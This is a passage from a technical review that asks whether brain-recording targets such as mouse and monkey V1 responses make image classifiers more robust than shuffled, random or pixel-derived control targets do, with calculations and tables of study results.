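The raw recordings gave no comparable boost, which Li and colleagues attribute to variability in the responses. Such variability particularly affects the similarity loss. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the variance in the responses comes from the image and the rest is independent noise. The noise makes each response vector longer but, on average, adds nothing to the dot product of two vectors, so measured similarities shrink to about $f$ times their true value. If $f$ is 0.1, a true similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.05. A target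 built from very noisy recordings is therefore close to all zeros, which is effectively what shuffling produces, and should help about as much. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the shuffled matrix resembles the output of a badly trained predictor.

They then measured the smallest perturbations that fooled every network except the one trained on raw recordings. For the $L_\infty$ norm, they used projected gradient descent, and for the $L_2$ norm, they used an attack that follows the boundary between two classes. They tuned the step sizes to make the attacks as strong as possible against each network. The table gives the median perturbation sizes and each target's gain as a share of the mouse-trained network's gain.

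| Similarity target | Median $L_\infty$ | Share of gain | Median $L_2$ | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0% | 0.09 | 0% |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 33% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Shuffled mouse V1 | 0.0030 | 56% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 100% | 0.13 | 100% |

Because the medians are rounded, the share of the gain achieved with shuffled responses could be anywhere from 44% to 67% under $L_\infty$, and it is even less certain under $L_2$. Under both norms, a substantial part of the gain required the right response for each image, but a substantial part didn't.

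The VGG result is more surprising. The VGG target contained accurate information about every image, from a network trained to recognize objects, yet it did no better than the shuffled target. Accurate image information was evidently not enough to produce the full gain, which counts against the simplest form of the rival explanation, that any informative target would work. But VGG is only one substitute, and the comparison may have been uneven. Li and colleagues believe that the predicted mouse similarities made a better target than the measured ones partly because they covered a wider range of values. If the VGG similarities covered a narrower range, that alone could have weakened their effect. A fairer test would first rescale the VGG similarities to the same range as the mouse similarities.

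The layer matched to the target may also have differed between conditions. Training determined which of five layers were matched, and usually only one was. With the mouse target, it was most often the fifth. Li and colleagues think the matched layer is whichever is easiest to adjust to the target. If so, a shuffled target may be easiest to match at a different layer.

All these gains are small in absolute terms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so a change of less than one step per pixel was typically enough to make even the mouse-trained network misclassify an image. Li and colleagues compare its median of 0.0034 with 0.029 for a leading adversarially trained network.

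In a later round using an improved response predictor, they added six more attacks and compared the unregularized, shuffled and mouse-trained networks under four norms. According to their text, the mouse-trained network was clearly the most robust under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, while attacks under $L_0$, which counts the pixels changed, worked equally well on all three networks. The figure caption, however, lists $L_0$ among the improvements and omits $L_2$. The advantage over the shuffled network is therefore best supported for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$.

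### Monkey V1 and a readout

Safarani and colleagues used a readout instead of a similarity loss. They fitted a model to the responses of 458 macaque neurons from 32 recording sessions, then used it to predict responses to all 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. They converted the images to grayscale. In each condition, they trained a version of VGG19 from five random starting points.

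The tests covered 14 common corruptions at five levels of severity, but no adversarial attacks. The summary score divides a network's accuracy on each corruption by the classification-only network's accuracy on the same corruption, then averages the ratios, so the classification-only network scores 100%.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 49.26% | 100% |
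| With predicted monkey responses | 46.28% | 118% |
| With recorded monkey responses | Not reported | 109% |
| With shuffled predicted responses | 44.70% | 98% |

The network trained on predicted monkey responses beat the classification-only network on 9 of the 14 corruptions. It improved mainly on noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, and did not improve on weather effects such as fog and snow. The shuffled network did not improve. Its share of the gain is $-2/18$, or about $-11\%$, which is best read as zero.

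The zero depends on the score used, however. The shuffled network was 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the classification-only network on clean images, but nearly as accurate on corrupted ones. If each robustness score is divided by the network's relative accuracy on clean images, the shuffled network rises to about 108% and the monkey-trained one to about 126%, which makes the shuffled share roughly 30%. This division favors networks that have lost clean accuracy, so the original score is better for a user who cares about correct answers on corrupted images. Even so, the shuffled target seems to have changed the network in some way.

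The recorded responses produced half of the gain, whereas Li and colleagues' raw recordings were much less useful. Safarani and colleagues attribute their smaller gain to noise and to the smaller set of images, which also didn't come from Tiny ImageNet. The choice of loss may explain why the recordings still helped. Noise in a neuron's responses raises the readout's error, but the best prediction for an image is still the neuron's average response to it. In similarity matching, noise shifts the target itself toward zero.

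In the robust-teacher control, the student was almost as robust as its teacher on most corruptions and classified 49.58% of clean images correctly, about as many as the classification-only network. So training through a readout can transfer robustness without lowering clean accuracy, at least when the target comes from another artificial network. The monkey-trained and shuffled networks probably lost clean accuracy because of their targets.

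Safarani and colleagues also tested whether robustness was related to how well a network predicted V1. They varied the ratio of neural to classification batches over 12 settings and fitted a regression that predicts robustness from V1 prediction and clean accuracy. The slope for V1 prediction was 54.72 with real responses and 0.26 with shuffled ones, about 200 times smaller. This ratio is imprecise because a slope depends on the range of its predictor, and networks trained on shuffled responses probably covered a very different range of prediction scores. The large slope with real responses fits the co-training hypothesis, but learning accurate image features from any source might improve both V1 prediction and robustness.

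### Why the shuffled targets may have behaved differently

The derivations above suggest an explanation that neither study tested. Li and colleagues' shuffled target could act directly on the network's features and push those of different images apart, which may have made the network somewhat more robust. Safarani and colleagues' readout could fit a shuffled target by predicting average responses, in which case the classification task would have largely determined what the shared layers learned.

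The type of perturbation can't account for the whole difference, because both studies tested Gaussian noise and the shuffled target helped against it only in the mouse study. The studies also differed in species, images, network and training procedure, and possibly in how they shuffled. Li and colleagues describe shuffling the similarity matrix but don't specify whether they moved whole images or scrambled individual entries. Scrambled entries would have been almost impossible to memorize, because the network would never have seen most image pairs. At their batch size, 40 passes through CIFAR-10 would have used about a million of the 12.5 million pairs. The network would have seen each image about 400 times, though, so some memorization was possible if they moved whole images.

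The drop in clean accuracy is the main evidence against this explanation. If the shuffled responses had not affected Safarani and colleagues' shared layers, the network should have performed about as well as the one trained only on classification, but it did clearly worse. The extra task alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the student of the robust teacher had the same kind of training without a drop. Perhaps the network memorized part of a fixed shuffle, or the random errors disturbed the shared layers early on, before the readout weights had shrunk. The explanation could then hold only in a weaker form, in which the signal from a shuffled readout target is mostly unhelpful noise, while the signal from a shuffled similarity target has a consistent direction.

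Researchers could test this without new recordings. They could repeat the mouse experiment with a target of exactly zero for every pair of different images. If the shuffled network's gain came from spreading images apart, this target should reproduce it without any brain responses. They could also train the same network on the same responses with each loss, using the same shuffle, and record how strong a signal reaches the shared layers. In the readout version, they could also fix the size of the readout weights and the value of $\sigma_n$, so that the network can't reduce the shuffled task's influence.

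So far, the two shuffled controls support different conclusions about generic regularization. In the mouse study, a target with no correct image information produced about half of the gain in adversarial robustness. In the monkey study, real responses helped and shuffled ones didn't, but the shuffled target may have been too weak to show what a stronger meaningless target could do.

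## Random targets that copy the statistics of brain activity

A shuffled target still consists of real brain responses, so if it improves a network, the benefit could come from anything that shuffling leaves intact, such as average firing rates or correlations between neurons. To find out which property matters, researchers can build a target from random numbers that match only chosen statistics of the brain responses. With recordings from monkey V1, such targets have produced much of the improvement in ordinary accuracy. They have done less well against weak adversarial attacks, although there is less evidence for this.

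### Building the target

The statistics form a rough ladder from crude to detailed.

| Statistics copied | How to generate the target | What it still lacks, besides image information |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean and variance | Independent Gaussian numbers | Differences between neurons, and correlations |
| Each neuron's distribution | Random draws from that neuron's own responses | Correlations between neurons |
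| Each neuron's mean, and the covariance | $y = m + Lz$ | Skewed distributions and other finer structure |
| Eigenspectrum | Random signals rescaled to the measured eigenvalues | Which neurons vary together |

In the third row, $m$ is the vector of the neurons' mean responses, $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $L$ is a matrix with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the neurons' responses. The eigenspectrum lists the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how much the responses vary along one of their main directions.

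An example from outside vision is *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, in which Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained networks to move a simulated arm while matching recordings from monkey motor cortex. For one control, they generated smooth Gaussian signals, rotated them onto their own principal components and rescaled each component to the corresponding cortical eigenvalue. For another, they fitted a distribution to the firing rates of each animal's neurons, simulated spike counts from it and averaged 20 simulated trials.

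Neuroscientists have a more general tool, the tensor maximum entropy method, which *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* credits to Elsayed and Cunningham. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method as drawing surrogate data that are as random as possible while keeping chosen means and covariances across times, neurons and stimuli. A robustness control should not preserve the covariance across stimuli. That covariance records which images evoke similar responses, so it is close to the similarity matrix, and copying it would restore the image information.

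The random targets should also copy the statistics of the responses used to train the network. If those responses are a model's predictions of brain activity, they vary less than the recordings do.

### Which statistics matter under each loss

A similarity loss depends on the average similarity between images and on how widely the similarities spread around it. If the experimenter has subtracted the mean response, the average is near zero, and for Gaussian targets the spread depends only on the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$:

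$$\text{SD of similarity} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_n \lambda_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2}.$$

The effective dimensionality $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the responses vary substantially. For 8,000 independent neurons with equal variance, the spread is the 0.011 calculated earlier. If the eigenvalues instead fall off as $1/n$, as researchers have reported for mouse V1, $D$ is only about 56 and the spread is about 0.13. A target that copies each neuron's distribution but not the covariance would then have a spread about twelve times too small, and would train the network to represent all images as almost equally unrelated.

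Matching the covariance should matter most for similarity losses. Canonical correlation subtracts the means, and its weights can undo any rescaling or invertible mixing of the neurons, so the target's mean, variance and covariance don't affect the result. In the deep version, the small network on the brain side can undo the same changes, though perhaps not perfectly in practice. With a readout, the best prediction for random responses is each neuron's mean, whatever the covariance, as the analysis of shuffled targets showed.

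An experiment that injected noise instead of training on a target gives some evidence that covariance affects robustness. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to one layer of a small network that classified pictures of clothing, keeping the total variance equal across conditions. Under a strong gradient attack, accuracy was 54% when the noise in the second layer had the full covariance, 37% when it kept only the separate variances and 26% when every unit had the same variance. In the first layer, however, separate variances did better than the full covariance (56% against 49%). These results show that matching the variance alone can miss something that affects robustness, but they don't show that brain covariance would help, because the covariance came from the network's own responses to attacked images.

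### Four similarity matrices for monkey V1

Federer and colleagues used public recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anesthetized monkeys. Over ten sessions, the monkeys saw 270 natural images for a tenth of a second each. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the responses to each pair of images, without subtracting the mean, and averaged the resulting matrices over sessions. They then trained CORNet-Z, a small network with layers named after visual areas, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. During the first 10 of 100 passes through the data, they also trained the network's V1 layer to match the monkey matrix. They repeated the training from ten random starting points for each condition.

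They compared four matrices:

- **V1:** the real responses.
- **V1 shuffled:** the real responses, reassigned to random images. Their description begins with whole response vectors but then specifies a separate permutation for each neuron.
- **Gaussian, V1 statistics:** 39 independent numbers per image, with the mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) of the monkey data. Thirty-nine was the average number of neurons per session.
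- **Gaussian, other mean:** the same, but with a mean of 5.

The network classified about 46.5% of test images correctly without a neural target and 49.7% with V1. The shuffled matrix did about as well as the real one. Both Gaussian matrices did worse than V1, but the one with V1 statistics did better than no target.

Federer and colleagues also looked at how bad the mistakes were. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. Mistaking a mouse for a hamster is a milder error than mistaking it for a skyscraper, because mice and hamsters are both in the "small mammals" superclass. Wrong answers chosen at random would be in the right superclass about 4% of the time.

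| Similarity target | Errors within the right superclass | Share of gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 0% |
| V1 | 23.9% | 100% |
| V1 shuffled | 23.9% | 100% |
| Gaussian, V1 statistics | 23.7% | 82% |
| Gaussian, other mean | 22.6% | −18% |

The total gain is only 1.1 percentage points, and the standard errors appear to be 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the differences among the top three targets are too small to interpret. The gap between the two Gaussian targets is clearer.

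### Why the two Gaussian targets differed

Neither Gaussian target contains any information about the images, and both have the same variance. But they differ in average similarity, which for independent numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, as noted earlier. To see why, let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be the random vectors for two images, each with $N$ elements. Then

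$$\mathbb{E}[v_i \cdot v_j] = N\mu^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|v_i\|^2\big] = N(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

and the expected cosine similarity is roughly the ratio of the two. With the V1 mean the formula gives $0.245/(0.245+0.339) \approx 0.42$. With a mean of 5 it gives $25/(25+0.339) \approx 0.99$. For vectors of 39 elements, individual similarities typically vary around these averages by about 0.12 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. The first target requires moderately different responses to different images, while the second requires nearly identical responses to every image.

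A network could reach a similarity of 0.99 by adding a large constant to all its features, which would leave the differences between images intact but small relative to the constant. That may be why the second target did so little damage.

Federer and colleagues concluded that a target helps more when its statistics are closer to those of V1. The calculation suggests that one statistic, the average similarity, accounts for much of the difference. Subtracting the mean first would test this by making the two Gaussian targets statistically identical, so any remaining difference in their effects would be due to chance.

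The same calculation exposes a weakness in the Gaussian target with V1 statistics. Real neurons differ in their average firing rates, and shuffling preserves those differences. If $\tau^2$ is the part of $\sigma^2$ that comes from differences between neurons' averages, the expected similarity between shuffled responses is

$$\frac{\mu^2 + \tau^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The Gaussian target gives every neuron the same mean, so its average similarity is probably lower than that of the monkey data it was built to copy. If half of the variance in the monkey data came from differences between neurons' average rates, the average similarity would be 0.71 instead of 0.42. About 20% of the Gaussian target's values are also negative, although neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The Gaussian target did worse than the shuffled target, but for these reasons the result doesn't show that it lacked anything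 more subtle than neurons' average rates.

The gain in accuracy also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. When Adam replaced the plain gradient descent used in the main experiments, accuracy rose to 49.2% for the network without a neural target and 50.1% for the V1-trained network. V1's advantage fell from 3.2 percentage points to 0.9, so most of the original gain was available without a neural target.

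### Random targets under canonical correlation

Pirlot and colleagues used the same small network, the same classification task and recordings from the same experiments, but replaced the similarity loss with deep canonical correlation. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, a larger gain than Federer and colleagues found. Accuracy with the shuffled version was within 0.4 points of accuracy with the real one, so the shuffled version reproduced at least 92% of the gain.

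Pirlot and colleagues also generated two random datasets, one with the mean and standard deviation of the V1 data and one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both gave accuracies close to those from the shuffled data. Ranked by accuracy, the order was real responses, shuffled responses, V1 statistics and standard Gaussian, which they describe as running from most to least brain-like. The difference between the last two probably means little, because canonical correlation is unaffected by the mean and scale of its inputs, so the two Gaussian datasets are essentially the same target. This also explains why a wrong mean mattered under the similarity loss but hardly at all here.

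Random numbers can still constrain the network under this loss. The network sees each of the 956 images about 2,000 times and can memorize the fixed random numbers paired with each one, which requires early features that distinguish the images.

ResNet-50, a much larger network, reached at best 68.6% accuracy with neural data, compared with 68.1% without it. Because the gain was only 0.5 percentage points, any control would have little to reproduce.

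### Attacks on the same networks

Pirlot and colleagues then attacked the small networks with the fast gradient sign method. Under weak and moderate attacks, the network trained on real responses was more robust than the one trained on shuffled responses, though the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. They concluded that the brain's detailed representations of images, not just their statistics, give some protection.

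The ranking changed as the attacks became stronger. The network trained on shuffled responses fell below the unregularized one, and the one trained on standard Gaussian numbers overtook the one trained on real responses. The networks trained on the two random datasets also did better than the one trained on shuffled responses. Pirlot and colleagues suspect that real responses paired with the wrong images interfere with the features the network is learning. This could happen if the shuffled responses still form clusters, because the network would then have to treat particular unrelated images as alike, which independent random numbers would not require. But no network could recognize the images under strong attacks, so the ranking there has little practical meaning.

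The advantage under moderate attacks is more interesting, but it was measured with only one attack, a weak one-step method. The main comparison also gave each target the loss weight that produced its best accuracy, 0.5 for the real responses and 0.75 for the shuffled ones. Because the two losses share a fixed total weight, the classification loss counted for half as much in the shuffled network. In a supplementary comparison, all four targets apparently had a weight of 0.75, and the real responses still did best against the weaker attacks, so the unequal weights are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

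Networks trained on human fMRI have been tested with stronger attacks, but the random control in those experiments doesn't copy the statistics of brain activity. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the control's targets as unstructured noise, and the original experiments generated them with an untrained response predictor. The control's failure to improve robustness therefore doesn't show whether targets matched to brain statistics would have helped.

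### Imposing an eigenspectrum without recordings

Researchers can also impose a statistic on the network directly, without assigning a target to any image. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) did this with the eigenspectrum. They drew on Stringer and colleagues' recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1, where the $n$th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to $1/n$. Stringer and colleagues had argued that this rate of decay balances detail against stability. If the eigenvalues fall off too slowly, fine details dominate the responses, and tiny changes in an image can change the responses abruptly. If they fall off too fast, the responses capture only a few features.

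The regularizer compares each eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ of a layer's activity with a target value $\gamma_n = \kappa/n$:

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge 10}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\kappa$ is chosen so that the two sequences agree at the tenth eigenvalue. The squared term penalizes any departure from $1/n$, and the second term adds a penalty when an eigenvalue is too large.

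Nassar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with three random seeds per condition. Regularizing a network with one hidden layer made it clearly more robust to both the fast gradient sign method and 40-step projected gradient descent. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, regularizing only the last one did not affect robustness, but regularizing all three improved it. In a CNN, regularizing the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

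This is evidence that some adversarial robustness requires no information about individual images, because the regularizer specifies only how the layer's activity varies overall. It doesn't show how much of a brain-trained network's gain comes from these overall statistics, since Nassar and colleagues didn't train a network on recordings for comparison. The brain-like $1/n$ spectrum also isn't necessary for robustness, since penalizing the network's sensitivity to each pixel gave more protection against attacks without producing that spectrum.

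Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, imposed spectra of the form $1/n^{\alpha}$ and varied $\alpha$ to test whether the brain's value is special. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, values of about 2 to 3 gave better protection than the brain-like value of 1. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates activity in fewer directions, whereas Nassar and colleagues had found that their single-layer network became more robust as its activity spread over more directions. A difference between the regularizers may partly explain this, since one constrains every eigenvalue after the ninth and the other constrains only the average slope over a chosen range. A benefit from controlling the spectrum is therefore not evidence that the spectrum should match the brain's.

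Experimenters also need to check that the network reaches the spectrum they chose. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) found that networks trained with weaker regularization often missed the intended exponent, so they sorted their networks by the exponent they measured. A single exponent may also not describe the biological spectrum. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) cites a recent finding that the spectrum in mouse V1 follows two different slopes.

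### A better-controlled test outside vision

Kapitonova and Ball avoided the problem of unequal tuning in their motor-control experiments by choosing the best loss weight for each target separately. They tried 40 weights per target, with 100 random seeds at each weight. They made six comparisons, pairing each of three monkeys' recordings with each of two kinds of network. In all six, the cortical target led to a lower median reaching error than the Gaussian, simulated-spike and shuffled targets.

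On the reaches used for training, the share of the gain that each control reproduced ranged from −36% to 57% for the Gaussian target, from −20% to 77% for the simulated spikes and from −125% to 31% for the shuffled responses. In the worst case, shuffled responses raised the median error from 24 to 39 square millimeters. Matching brain statistics wasn't enough here. But a target computed from the monkeys' recorded movements did almost as well as the cortical target. It had the lowest error in 8 of 18 comparisons, and the cortical target had the lowest in the other 10. The random targets' failure therefore doesn't establish that the useful information had to come from a brain.

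The cortical target also beat all three controls when Kapitonova and Ball added noise to the sensory signals of one kind of network. This tested robustness to random noise rather than to adversarial attacks, and arm movements may depend on different properties of brain activity than image recognition does.

### How the verdict depends on the outcome

The evidence is weak that V1 responses improve accuracy on clean images beyond what generic regularization does. Under two losses, training with shuffled responses matched or nearly matched the accuracy of training with real ones, and under canonical correlation even random numbers from a standard Gaussian came close.

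Results with label noise were similar. Federer and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with wrong ones and found that V1-trained networks still classified the test images better than networks without a neural target. With 10% wrong labels, random targets with V1 statistics also improved accuracy. This is robustness to errors in the training labels, since the test images were unaltered. A target could help by making wrong labels harder to memorize, without making the network less sensitive to changes in an image. Federer and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether random targets would reproduce gains in adversarial robustness.

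The real V1 responses had a visible advantage only under attack, and the evidence comes from one weak attack method at moderate strengths. Robustness to attack is worth measuring separately because, in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gerum and colleagues, it was highest with strong regularization and exponents around 3, while accuracy was highest with weak regularization and exponents below 1. A control tuned for accuracy may therefore be far from the best settings for robustness, and if it fails under attack, the cause could be the tuning rather than the missing brain data. None of these studies tested a random target with the full covariance of V1 responses against strong attacks on an image classifier.

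## Targets made without brain recordings

To test whether useful image information has to come from a brain, researchers need a target that describes every image accurately without using recordings. Shuffled and random targets cannot test this. The closest anyone has come to replacing mouse V1 recordings is a target that Attias and colleagues calculated from pixels. It made a network about as robust to noise and two black-box attacks as the mouse target did, but they ran no white-box attacks.

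### Building the target

The simplest source of targets is the image itself. Attias and colleagues flatten each picture into a list of pixel values, subtract the mean, scale the list to unit norm and take the dot product for each pair of pictures. This gives a similarity matrix of the same form as the one Li and colleagues computed from mouse responses. For a readout or canonical correlation, the pixel values could replace the neural responses.

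A network with random weights can also supply the target, but it is not an entirely neutral control. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares vision models with human fMRI, one untrained network scored high on a measure of brain alignment when the images were synthetic, apparently because of its architecture alone. Training a student network to match a random one can also improve the student's features. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) trained students this way without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to their features. On CIFAR-10 the classifier reached 46.02% with the student's features, 35.50% with the teacher's and 39.02% with the raw pixels. Since the student's features were better than the teacher's, the improvement must have come from the process of matching. These figures measure accuracy, though, and the untrained predictor of Shao and colleagues did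 not improve robustness.

A trained network supplies richer information, but results depend on the teacher. The VGG features that Li and colleagues tried worked no better than shuffled mouse responses. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) suggests one reason. It adds a loss that matches a teacher's features to certified training, which aims for networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one showed that the teacher's robustness was key to the method's success. The teacher only had to process clean images, as the brain does in co-training. However, an ordinary teacher is a better matched control for a brain, because a robust teacher has already been trained to be robust.

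Simulated neurons resemble the brain target most closely in form. A standard model of one type of V1 neuron computes

$$r_k(x) = \sqrt{(g_k \cdot x)^2 + (h_k \cdot x)^2},$$

where $g_k$ and $h_k$ are two small striped patterns with the same position, orientation and stripe width, offset by a quarter of a cycle. The response is large when the image contains an edge of that orientation and changes little if the edge moves slightly. An experimenter can simulate thousands of such units and give them whatever noise the comparison requires. But the model itself came out of decades of recordings. If it worked as well as mouse data, new recordings would be unnecessary for the gain, while knowledge of the brain might still be necessary.

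Kapitonova and Ball built a target of this kind for their simulated arm. They arranged reach directions in a ring, because motor cortex is organized partly by direction. On the reaches used for training, the ring target reproduced between −12% and 83% of the cortical target's gain in accuracy, while a target computed from recorded movements reproduced between 65% and 126%. When they added noise to the arm's sensory signals, the cortical target did better than the movement target for one monkey, and the difference was not statistically significant for the other two. A target computed from task-relevant data was therefore a much stronger control than one based on a principle from neuroscience.

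Principles borrowed from the brain can make vision networks more robust, even without brain recordings. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that CNNs become more robust with a topographic regularizer, which encourages neighboring units to respond alike, as neighboring cortical neurons often do.

### Replacing mouse V1 with pixel similarity

Attias and colleagues repeated the mouse experiment with a matrix of pixel similarities in place of the predicted V1 similarities. They had retrained the response predictors on six of the mouse scans and found that predicted V1 similarity had a correlation of 0.83 with pixel similarity, as mentioned earlier. Pixel similarity therefore accounts for about 69% of the variance in the V1 target ($0.83^2$). The V1 similarities are also more widely spread than the pixel similarities.

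They otherwise kept the original set-up, trained seven networks per condition and tested them in three main ways:

- Gaussian noise.
- Transferred perturbations, which they computed on an unregularized network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and then applied to the others.
- The Boundary Attack, which starts with a perturbation large enough to fool the network and shrinks it step by step, using only the network's answers.

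Plain pixel similarity made the network somewhat more robust to noise and to the Boundary Attack, but not to transferred FGSM. They then replaced each pixel similarity with one of three values:

$$S^{Th}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} > Th,\\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} < -Th,\\ 0 & \text{if } |S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}| \le Th. \end{cases}$$

In practice the outer values are slightly less than 1 and slightly more than −1, because arctanh is infinite at exactly 1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.8, this target performed about as well as the mouse V1 target.

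| Similarity target | Gaussian noise | Boundary Attack | Transferred FGSM | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixels | Some gain | Some gain | No gain | Not reported |
| Thresholded pixels | About equal to mouse V1 | About equal to mouse V1 | About equal to mouse V1 | No gain |
| Mouse V1 | Gain | Gain | Gain | No gain |

The share of gain reproduced is therefore close to 1 on the three tests where the mouse target helped. Both targets failed against SimBA, but this is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many unrelated regularizers would presumably fail there too.

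The pixel target also helped when the matching step used CIFAR-10 pictures, which the network was already learning to classify, so a gain of this kind doesn't require a second set of images. The improvement extended to color images, to a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, and to common corruptions averaged over all 15 types. Networks trained with the pixel target did not match leading adversarially trained models, and Attias and colleagues don't present the method as a competitor to them.

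The method made the network noticeably more robust with only 1,000 photographs, and even with 100. The number of pairs used in training may partly explain why so few images are enough. At the reported batch sizes, a training run uses 16 pairs at each of 31,250 steps, or 500,000 pairs in total. A set of 1,000 images contains 499,500 different pairs, so most of the extra pairs in a larger set would go unused. That doesn't explain why 100 images help, since they form only 4,950 pairs and each would be used about 100 times. Evidently the network can learn something useful from a small number of different pairs.

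### What the threshold changes

The thresholded target pushes the features of two pictures toward right angles unless their pixels are very similar or nearly opposite. When the pixels are very similar, it pushes the features to point the same way. Attias and colleagues suggest that the network learns to treat these pictures as small perturbations of each other.

The differences that the network learns to ignore can be large. Two pixel vectors scaled to length one are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart, which is 0.63 at a similarity of 0.8, so the network learns to ignore differences of up to 63% of an image's length. By comparison, an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 moves an image by only about 13% of its length if the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring large differences between photographs could plausibly make the early layers less sensitive overall,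 but it doesn't guarantee protection against small adversarial changes, because an attacker chooses the most damaging direction.

According to Attias and colleagues, most of the effect is in the earliest convolutional layer. Their layer weights support this for ImageNet photographs, where the first of five candidate layers received an average weight of 0.62. When the matching step used CIFAR-10 pictures, that layer received less than 0.01, and most of the weight went to the next two. The network became more robust with both image sets, so the gain doesn't depend on matching at the first layer.

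A supplementary experiment asked which parts of the target matter. The networks trained on only some of the image pairs:

- Only pairs with a target of 0.
- Only pairs with a target of 1 or −1.
- Pairs with a target of 0 or 1.
- Pairs with a target of 0 or −1.
- Clear cases only, using two thresholds and leaving out the pairs whose similarity fell between them.

Attias and colleagues plot the results for three sets of images but draw no conclusion in the text. The version with only zeros deserves more attention than they give it, because it is almost the same as the all-zero target that would test whether shuffled mouse responses help by spreading images apart. Unrelated photographs probably rarely have a pixel similarity above 0.8, so nearly every pair would have a target of zero, and the only image information left would be which few pairs to skip. If this version reproduced the full gain,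 the thresholded target would be closer to generic regularization than to a description of the images. If the gain required the pairs with a target of 1, it would depend on information about which images are alike.

### How far the pixel result goes

The pixel experiment used only black-box tests, so it does not show whether pixels can reproduce the mouse target's advantage under the white-box attacks of Li and colleagues. The transfer test is also ambiguous, because a network can resist transferred perturbations just by differing from the network used to generate them.

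The Boundary Attack avoids that problem, but Attias and colleagues ran it for only 50 steps by default, compared with 10,000 in one of their later analyses. Li and colleagues show that their attacks find smaller perturbations the longer they run. The perturbation size after 50 steps may therefore partly reflect how fast the attack progresses on each network, and the networks' ranking could change with more steps.

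Tuning the threshold gave the pixel target an extra chance to do well, because the mouse target has no threshold to tune. Attias and colleagues accepted a combination of threshold and matching strength if the network kept at least 90% of the unregularized network's clean accuracy and was more accurate than that network under attack. They checked accuracy under attack with the same kinds of attack that they used for their reported results. In an earlier conference version, *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) report tuning both settings for each combination of datasets.

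This probably doesn't account for the whole result. All six combinations with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the classification task used the same strength and threshold (0.8), and the search was not extensive. Only some of the experiments with MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures needed other values. It is therefore more certain that there is a gain than that it exactly equals the gain from mouse V1.

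The comparison also changed both the source of the similarities and their form. Attias and colleagues compared plain pixels, thresholded pixels and plain mouse V1. Adding thresholded mouse V1 would complete the design. If it did clearly better than thresholded pixels, the mouse data would contain something useful that pixels lack, and thresholding the pixels would have been compensating for that lack. If the two did equally well, the brain data would add nothing on those tests.

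Another useful comparison would stretch the plain pixel similarities to match the distribution of the mouse similarities, while keeping their order. If this alone produced robustness to transferred FGSM, the mouse target's advantage over plain pixels would come from its wider range, not from the content of the recordings.

There is already fairly strong evidence that brain data isn't needed to make networks robust to Gaussian noise. The mouse experiment's most striking result was for noise, and targets computed from the photographs with simple arithmetic worked about as well as the mouse recordings.

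### The response predictor as a source of robustness

The heavy regularization of the mouse response predictor may account for some of the robustness that researchers attribute to the brain.

A linear predictor shows how. Suppose a neuron's true sensitivity to one direction of variation among the images is $w_k$, and the images vary along that direction with variance $s_k^2$. Fitting the predictor with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on its squared weights gives, on average,

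$$\hat w_k = \frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \lambda}\, w_k .$$

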